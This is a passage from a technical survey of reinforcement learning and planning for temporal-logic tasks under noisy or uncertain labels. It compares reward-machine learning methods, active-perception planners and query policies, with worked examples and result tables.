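| RG-B | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 2.23% |
| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

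The share generally rises with noise and task length, though not on RG-B. The examples accumulate during training, and ILASP has to prove that no machine scores better.

Noise caused more problems for the 2024 version. Its agents relearned the machine more often as noise increased, and in the noisiest CoffeeMail test many did so too late in training to train a new policy. With all three Coffee sensors noisy, runs at 50% confidence did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 75% confidence. In the 2026 version, which collects more traces between checks, agents relearned the machine about as often at every noise level.

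### Correcting the labels first

Verginis and colleagues keep the exact learner of Xu and colleagues and try to correct its input. Their agent stores a probability for every proposition in every cell and updates it by Bayes' rule. The learner receives only definite labels, which contain each proposition whose probability is at least 0.5.

If these labels changed after every reading, the stored counterexamples would soon contradict one another. The agent therefore keeps a fixed working map, which supplies the labels for the machine, and a second map, which it updates with every new reading. After each episode, it measures the difference between the maps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the total over all cells and propositions reaches a threshold, the agent replaces the working map with the second map and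 discards its machine, counterexamples and action values.

Restarting is necessary because a single wrong label can make the task impossible to express. Suppose the only error in the ten-cell office described earlier is a false obstacle label in the fourth cell of the top row. An agent that fetches coffee and walks through this cell to the office gets the trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office}⟩ and a reward of 1. If it instead steps down from the third cell into a real obstacle and continues to the office, it gets the same trace but no reward. Other errors are harmless, such as mistaking water for coffee when the agent may bring either.

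When no machine fits, the solver may keep trying larger ones. In tests on house floor plans, Verginis and colleagues limited the solver to machines with at most four states and to 20 stored episodes. If the solver failed, they kept the last valid machine.

They prove that the method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 under two conditions. The thresholded labels must be correct in every cell from some episode onwards, and each episode must last at least 2^(|S|+1) × (|U| + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| and |U| are the numbers of environment and machine states. For a grid of 108 cells, this is more than 10³³ steps. Their OfficeWorld episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the theorem does not explain why the experiments succeeded.

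For each task, they simulated four sensor models. The table gives the range of training steps after which the median run succeeded:

| Task | Runs per model | With map updates | With a random map, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: bedroom or office, then kitchen | 375 | 40,100–48,900 | 189,900 |
| House: kitchen, then bathroom, avoiding certain rooms | 35 | 122,200–146,700 | no machine found |
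| OfficeWorld: coffee, mail, then office, avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 737,600–818,300 | not tested |
| Craft world: build stairs in five stages | 10 | 1,242,800–1,825,600 | not tested |

The figure of 189,900 covers only 63 of the 75 floor plans, because Verginis and colleagues left out 12 where the search for a machine took too long. Q-learning and a deep version of it never learned the tasks in OfficeWorld and the craft world. Both methods also had to use random labels that never improved, so their failures do not show how much the learned machine contributed.

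The sensor's accuracy hardly affected the training time. In OfficeWorld, training took a median of 776,000 steps with either a perfect sensor or one that was always wrong. The agent knew the error rates, so it could reverse the readings of the sensor that was always wrong. A sensor gives no information only if it fires equally often whether or not a proposition holds. The agent also received readings about every cell at every step, so its map became accurate long before it had learned a policy. A robot that senses only its immediate surroundings would need much longer.

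### What each method needs

Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same task with the same sensors. They make different demands:

| | Prob-IRM | Verginis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | end of episode and success | reward at every step |
| Information about labels | a probability for each proposition | readings with known error rates |
| Facts about each place | may change between episodes | must stay the same |
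| State space in the tests | discrete and continuous | grids only |
| Size of the machine | up to ten states allowed | more than seven states took too long |
| Guarantee of convergence | none | only if the labels become correct |

The map helps in a building that never changes, because the agent can use each visit to correct earlier errors. If the layout changes between episodes, the map is useless, as Parać and colleagues point out. Prob-IRM works in both cases, but the labels it gets from a noisy sensor don't improve with training. Neither method works well when the sensor always mistakes a poster for a coffee machine. The map assigns a higher probability to the wrong label with each reading, and Prob-IRM's samples contain false coffee labels whenever the agent passes the poster.

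*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the sensor and uses a SAT solver to find the labels and the machine's transitions together. The main constraints require certain pairs of trajectories to lead to different machine states.

### Machines that never settle

Finite penalties let Prob-IRM ignore errors, but they also remove ISA's convergence guarantee. Parac and colleagues show this with a noise-free task in which the agent succeeds by visiting either A on its left or B on its right. An edge adds 6 to the total the learner minimizes, and the penalties always add up to 10.

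A machine that accepts only A scores 6 plus the penalty for B, and a machine that accepts only B scores 6 plus the penalty for A. The correct machine needs both edges and scores 12. Since the two penalties add up to 10, the smaller one is at most 5, so one of the incomplete machines always scores 11 or less and is chosen over the correct machine.

The learner can also switch between the incomplete machines forever. Suppose the agent keeps producing episodes that contradict its current machine:

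| Machine in the sequence | Traces to A | Traces to B | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2nd | 1 | 2 | B |
| 3rd | 3 | 2 | A |
| 4th | 3 | 4 | B |
| 10th | 15 | 19 | B |
| 100th | 1.24 billion | 1.52 billion | B |

The first few switches take only two new traces each, but later ones take more because the new traces have to outweigh the old ones. The 10th machine takes seven, and the 100th takes about 500 million. A trained policy also tends to keep to one route, which stabilises the machine, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice. Their default settings make this example even less likely, because with a total of 3,200, even a fairly rare route outweighs the penalty for an edge.

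### Steps that the environment always forces

A learned machine can also fit every trace and still omit part of the task. Parac and colleagues imagine a Coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing through the coffee location. Every trace that contains the office also contains coffee, so a machine with a single edge, "office", predicts every outcome correctly. A learner biased toward simple machines returns this one, which omits the coffee step. ISA and the method of Xu and colleagues have the same problem, and better sensors do not solve it.

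The omission doesn't affect the rewards as long as the building stays the same. But the agent loses the intermediate stage that would have guided its learning, and if someone opens a second door to the office, the machine will accept an agent that arrives without coffee. Noise can help here, because if the office sensor gives a false alarm before the agent has reached the coffee and the episode continues, the trace is evidence against the single-edge machine.

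A more reliable remedy is to give the learner negative examples, which are traces that its machine would accept but that cannot occur in the environment. Parac and colleagues cite Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024), who generate such traces up to a chosen length and relearn the machine until none remain. The right length depends on the task and is hard to choose.

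## Acting to find out which propositions hold

An agent's actions affect what it observes as well as which events occur. In Li and colleagues' Kitchen task, the robot must enter the kitchen to find out which chores are done. An optimal policy for the equivalent POMDP enters whenever the information is worth more than the small penalty for opening the door. Such policies are hard to find, so some researchers build the search for information into their methods. Most of them describe tasks with formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of reward machines. The difference matters little for tasks that end after finitely many steps, because their formulas, called co-safe formulas, translate into finite automata much like the Coffee machine.

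### Known probabilities, revealed on arrival

In the simplest case, the agent knows in advance how likely each proposition is in each place. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, plan for a robot that moves between regions and observes without error which propositions hold in a region when it arrives. The propositions' truth values are drawn at random again on every visit, which suits facts that change faster than the robot travels, such as whether a parking space is free.

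This problem is an ordinary MDP if each state consists of a region v and the set Z of propositions the robot found there. The probability of moving to (v′, Z′) is the probability of reaching v′ times the probability of finding Z′ there. Ding and colleagues compute the second probability with the product formula for independent propositions. They pair these states with the states of the task's automaton and use a linear program to find the policy with the highest probability of success.

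Suppose a robot in a corridor has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. The nearest kitchen has coffee on 80% of visits. With the Coffee machine, the combined process is:

| Current state | Move | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, u₀ | to the kitchen | kitchen with coffee, u₁ | 0.8 |
| Corridor, u₀ | to the kitchen | kitchen without coffee, u₀ | 0.2 |
| Kitchen without coffee, u₀ | back | corridor, u₀ | 1 |
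| Kitchen with coffee, u₁ | back | corridor, u₁ | 1 |
| Corridor, u₁ | to the office | office, accepting | 1 |

Let x be the probability of eventual success from the corridor in u₀. Then x = 0.8 + 0.2x, so x = 1. The robot keeps returning to the kitchen until it finds coffee, which takes 1.25 visits on average.

If the kitchen's coffee machine instead either works or is permanently broken, the same plan succeeds only 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the robot returns to the broken machine forever. It should try a second kitchen after the first failure. If the machine there works with probability 0.5, the chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

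In Ding and colleagues' own example, a robot patrols indefinitely, repeatedly collecting an assignment, observing the required event, and returning for the next assignment. In 40% of assignments, the event is in a region where the robot observes it on only 80% of its visits. The combined process has 780 states, and the program took about 7 seconds to find a policy that succeeds with probability 1. If the event instead had an 80% chance of always being visible and a 20% chance of never being visible, the probability of success would be 0.8, because the robot is certain to receive this assignment eventually.

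### Looking again before acting

For facts that stay the same, the agent can keep a map of probabilities and improve it with each reading. Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, combine such a map with a test of whether the agent knows enough to act. The agent knows how its actions move it and how often its sensors err. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe the procedure:

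1. The agent takes readings of the propositions in all places and updates the map by Bayes' rule.
2. It measures how much the map has changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Verginis and colleagues do. If the change is below a threshold, it takes the next step of its current plan.
3. Otherwise, it sets every proposition to its more probable value and computes the best plan for the resulting map.
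4. It estimates how likely this plan is to succeed given the actual probabilities.
5. If the risk of failure is below a second threshold, it takes a step. If not, it first acts to reduce its uncertainty.

Step 3 thresholds the probabilities, but step 4 uses the original values again. Suppose the agent gives a working coffee machine a probability of 0.6. On the rounded map the machine certainly works, so the plan appears to have no risk. With the actual probability, the risk is 0.4. If the agent accepts a risk of at most 0.1, it has to look again. With a sensor that is 90% accurate either way, a positive reading raises the probability to 0.93 and the agent can proceed. A negative reading lowers it to 0.14, so the rounded map no longer contains the machine and the agent needs another plan.

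Calculating the risk exactly requires considering every possible map, and OfficeWorld has 2⁸⁶⁴ of them because each of its 864 combinations of cell and proposition can be true or false. The agent instead draws N random maps from its belief and averages the plan's probability of success over them. The chance that this average is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²), regardless of the size of the map, so about 740 maps are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% probability.

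In Ghasemi and colleagues' navigation tests, the agent performed better as it learned more about its environment. But the map treats sensor errors as independent, so an error that repeats with every observation also lowers the estimated risk, and the risk check then allows the agent to follow the wrong plan.

### A second policy that decides when to query

Both of these methods need a model of how the agent moves. *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its agent learns one policy for moving and another that decides, after each move, whether to query the detector.

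The agent's belief covers what remains of the task. Suppose the instruction is "go to a and then b, or go to c and then d". The agent queries the detector, which returns probability 0.8 for a and 0.2 for c. The agent now has two possible remaining tasks:

- With probability 0.8, it still has to reach b, or else c and then d.
- With probability 0.2, it still has to reach d, or else a and then b.

Each remaining formula serves as a machine state, and the update has the same form as independent belief updating (IBU). The detector's probabilities for the propositions and for "no event" add to 1, so two propositions can never hold at once. If the agent doesn't query, the step counts as having no event, and the belief stays the same.

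A neural network converts each remaining formula into a vector. Both policies take as input the sum of these vectors, weighted by the beliefs. The agent receives a reward of 1 when both the true task and one of the agent's possible remaining tasks are complete, so training requires true labels.

Hatanaka and colleagues tested the agent on a 7-by-7 grid. In cells marked "ab", either a or b holds, and which one stays the same for the whole episode. Half the episodes have an "expert" detector, which gives the true event a probability of 0.95 in 95% of cases. The other half have a "beginner", which always returns 0.5 for each. The agent isn't told which one it has. It can finish the task by way of an "ab" cell, which earns an extra 0.4 but requires knowing whether a or b occurred, or by a safe route. Simple arithmetic gives the expected returns:

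| Behaviour | Expert | Beginner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the "ab" reading | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Always take the safe route | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rely on the reading only if the detector is confident | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

To make needless queries harmful, Hatanaka and colleagues ended the episode in failure with probability 10% whenever the agent queried in an empty cell. They compared four agents, each trained with 15 random seeds:

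| Agent | Return | Right choice of route | Empty cells entered per episode | Return on longer, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and query policy | 1.13 | 95.1% | 9.3 | 1.07 |
| Most likely label and query policy | 0.99 | 49.1% | 7.0 | 0.96 |
| Belief, query at every step | 0.99 | 64.5% | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| Belief, querying as one of the ordinary actions | 1.01 | 49.6% | 15.3 | 0.68 |

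The full method's return is close to the best possible, 1.17. The agent with most likely labels scores about as much as one that always chooses the same route, since rounding gives the same label whether the detector returned 0.95 or 0.5. The differences in return are small because the test leaves little room for improvement. On tasks of the trained length, the differences in the choice of route are statistically significant, but none of the differences in return is.

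### Why fewer queries can help

The penalty changed which cells the agent entered. An agent that queried in nine empty cells would avoid failure only 39% of the time. The agent that had to query at every step learned to walk through cells with events instead, so it rarely failed by querying in an empty cell. But those events can advance the task along a route the agent did not want, which may explain why it often ended up on the wrong route.

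The 10% failure rate stands in for the harm that false positives do. A failure ends the episode at once, whereas real false positives build up in the belief. The detector also made no errors outside the "ab" cells. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to avoid harmful queries, but it does not measure how much false progress this prevents.

Simple arithmetic suggests that querying selectively could greatly reduce errors. With a 1% false-alarm rate, querying at five steps instead of all 100 lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 63% to 5%. Choosing where to query also raises the base rate, the share of queried cells where the proposition holds. If half the queried cells contain coffee, 99% of the OfficeWorld coffee sensor's detections are correct, instead of 65%. An agent that queries each place only once also avoids the inflated beliefs that IBU produces from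 repeated readings.

However, an agent that does not query can miss real events. If it steps on a decoration in OfficeWorld without querying, the true machine rejects the episode while the agent's belief stays unchanged. Hatanaka and colleagues' experiments did not test this danger, because no event could make their tasks impossible. In these experiments, the possibilities the agent considered also always included the true remaining task.

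In a second test, a simulated robot arm with a camera inspected pipes, and the uncertain proposition was whether a meter reading was normal. The full method again chose the right route most often. Hatanaka and colleagues also demonstrated the system with a person as the detector. The person inspects the equipment whenever the query policy issues a query, so making fewer queries also reduces the person's work.

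### Planning on a map with uncertain labels

Recent planners for fixed but unknown labels are designed to keep a robot from returning endlessly to a broken coffee machine. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), the robot starts with a probability for each possible label in each cell and reads the labels of nearby cells without error. It replans whenever a label differs from its belief.

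The planner subtracts β for every step until the task is complete. The penalty for breaking a rule is β / (1 − γ), the same as for never finishing. Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot always completes the task if its readings are correct and a possible route to success always remains. This holds because each plan either finishes the task or takes the robot to a cell with an unknown label, and there are only finitely many such cells.

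They compared this planner with an earlier one by Guo and Zavlanos, which plans once and assumes that labels come and go. The robot had to visit a pick-up point and then a delivery point on 500 random maps:

| Planner | Maps completed | Mean path length | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
| Guo and Zavlanos | 139 | 6.00 | 6.0 |
| Guo and Zavlanos, with map updates and replanning | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 |

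Guo and Zavlanos's robot succeeded only where its first guess was right, which is also why its paths were short. Otherwise it waited for a label that never appeared. Updating the map and replanning removed all of these failures, so the advantage of Taheri and Aksaray's planner itself is mainly speed. On a map of 400 cells, all with uncertain labels, it computed a policy in 0.8 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for Guo and Zavlanos's planner. Guo and Zavlanos, like Ding and colleagues, give each possible label in a cell its own state, while Taheri and Aksaray put the label probabilities on the transitions between states.

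Outside such grids, the robot also has to find the objects. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (Salanova, Morilla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that searches an unfamiliar home while carrying out a task, such as going to the washing machine and then the bed without going near the sofa. A vision-language model identifies objects and rooms in the camera images. The planner scores three kinds of destination: unexplored areas, places where a needed object is likely to be (such as near a microwave when the robot needs a fridge), and objects that would advance the task. The robot may detour up to four metres to reach a high-scoring destination.

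One of the comparison methods is an adaptation of Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, whose robots update their plans as they learn a map of landmarks. In Salanova and colleagues' version, the robot searches only for the object it needs next. The table gives the number of successful episodes out of 36 for each type of task:

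| Type of task | Explore everything, then plan | Kantaros and colleagues, adapted | Salanova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one object | 23 | 30 | 29 |
| Visit three in order | 20 | 29 | 28 |
| Visit two, avoid a third | 0 | 28 | 29 |
| Complete two sequences | 4 | 21 | 23 |
| Choose between two sequences | 0 | 22 | 26 |

Exploring first failed on every task with something to avoid, because the robot went near forbidden objects or visited objects in the wrong order while exploring. Gathering information can therefore itself make propositions true. Overall, the new planner succeeded only slightly more often than the adapted method, 135 times to 130. It travelled less far in every type of task, for example 23.5 metres instead of 38.9 when it had to avoid an object.

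Most of the robot's failures came from not finding an object. It also uses thresholding, discarding detections with a confidence below 0.65 and treating the rest as real objects. Its search reduces uncertainty about where things are, but the robot does not go back to check a doubtful detection.

### Rewarding information directly

Sometimes the agent's user wants to know what happened as well as to have the task done, as when a security robot has to report whether there was an intruder. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks*, therefore include information in the objective. Let W be 1 if the agent completes the task, and let Z be 1 if the event in question has occurred. The agent looks for a policy that minimises

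H(Z | Y) − α P(W = 1),

where Y is everything the agent has observed and done, and H is the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about Z and is 0 if the agent always knows the answer. The weight α sets the importance of the task.

The method simulates episodes and uses the known POMDP to compute how much uncertainty remains after each one. It then makes the actions in informative or successful episodes more likely. Episodes have a fixed length, which avoids the problem that tasks without a time limit are undecidable.

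In the example, a drone has five steps to deal with a ground robot that is equally likely to be harmless or hostile. The drone should visit a certain place if the robot is harmless and intercept the robot if it is hostile. It sees the robot with probability 0.9 when both are in the same place, and never otherwise. When both types of robot could end up in the same place, the final entropy was 0.127 and the drone completed the task with probability 0.468. When their destinations were different, the entropy fell to 0.056 and the probability of completion rose to 0.501.

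Shi and colleagues also report that the first of these policies succeeds with probability 0.667 if the robot is always harmless and 0.852 if it is always hostile. But the policy's only input is the drone's observations, so if the two types are equally likely, its success probability should be the average, 0.76. The reported value is 0.468, and this inconsistency makes the completion figures hard to rely on.

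An entropy term can also favor a policy that is certain to fail over one that may succeed. Suppose Z is whether the task is complete. Under one policy, the agent completes the task half the time but never finds out whether it did, so the entropy is 1 bit and the objective is 1 − 0.5α. Under another, the agent does nothing and knows that it has failed, so the entropy and the objective are both 0. If α is below 2, minimizing the objective favors doing nothing.

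### What each method has to know

Hatanaka and colleagues' agent is the only one of these that learns to act by trial and error without a model of its environment:

| Method | Needed in advance | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | probabilities of all moves and propositions | nothing |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | probabilities of all moves, sensor error rates | the map |
| Hatanaka and colleagues | true labels for the rewards in training | both policies |
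| Taheri and Aksaray | effects of all moves, initial label probabilities, an accurate short-range sensor | the map |
| Salanova and colleagues | a trained vision-language model, hand-set scores | the map |
| Shi and colleagues | the complete POMDP | the policy |

A robot in a building with a known floor plan may well have what the map-based planners need. If the robot's movements are hard to model, learning is more realistic, but someone has to supply the true labels.

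### Propositions about the agent's own belief

Another option is to replace the propositions with ones about the agent's beliefs. For example, "the agent has coffee" becomes "the agent is at least 95% sure that it has coffee", which the agent can check because it can compute its own belief. An ordinary automaton can then read the new proposition without error, and the agent has a reason to look for evidence until its belief is high enough.

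Planners have used this idea for some time. In *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019), the task is a formula about beliefs, and the planner adds actions that raise the robot's confidence when the formula requires it. Kantaros and colleagues also use propositions that state how probable a condition must be. Taheri and Aksaray object that a planner using such thresholds ignores every place below the threshold and treats all places above it alike, which can make plans inefficient.

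Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, have a drone locate a moving target on a 4-by-4 grid. The drone must become more than 90% sure of the target's position before it goes to a landing zone. Its sensor shows only the diagonal direction of a nearby target, and its reading is random even when the drone is directly above the target. Xuan and Wang combine the exact belief with a four-state automaton and choose each move by simulating 2,000 possible futures with a known model. The drone succeeded in 87 of 100 runs, after 41 steps on average.

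Success here means that the drone's belief about the target's location passed the threshold and the drone then landed. If its model is correct, that belief is right in more than 90% of the cases in which it passes the threshold, so a run can count as a success even though the target is elsewhere. In a task with three such stages, each with a belief of exactly 95% and independent errors, all three beliefs are correct only about 86% of the time.

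Even with exact beliefs, an agent whose objective is to become sure that a proposition holds can choose a plan that makes it less likely to be right. Suppose the agent must become at least 95% sure that it has coffee. One plan always leaves it 94% sure. Another leaves it 96% sure half the time and 50% sure the other half. The agent chooses the second plan because only that plan can reach 95%, even though it gets coffee only 73% of the time, compared with 94% for the first.

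Inexact beliefs cause more trouble because the agent can become confident of something false. In Gold Mining under IBU, four digs in the pyrite cell rated 0.6 raise the belief in gold to 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97. The robot then meets a 95% requirement without any gold, much as agents can inflate rewards that are based on their beliefs. Counting each cell only once prevents this. The requirement can also be impossible to meet. If the OfficeWorld coffee sensor repeats its errors and the agent accounts for this, its belief stays at 65% however often it looks at the same machine, even if it has coffee.

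The wording of a proposition also matters when the agent must avoid an event. In the simplified Traffic Light example, a car that reverses through the intersection never becomes more than 90% sure that it crossed on red. Reversing is therefore allowed under the rule "never be 95% sure of having crossed on red", but the rule "always be 95% sure of not having crossed on red" forbids it, so the car has to face the light.
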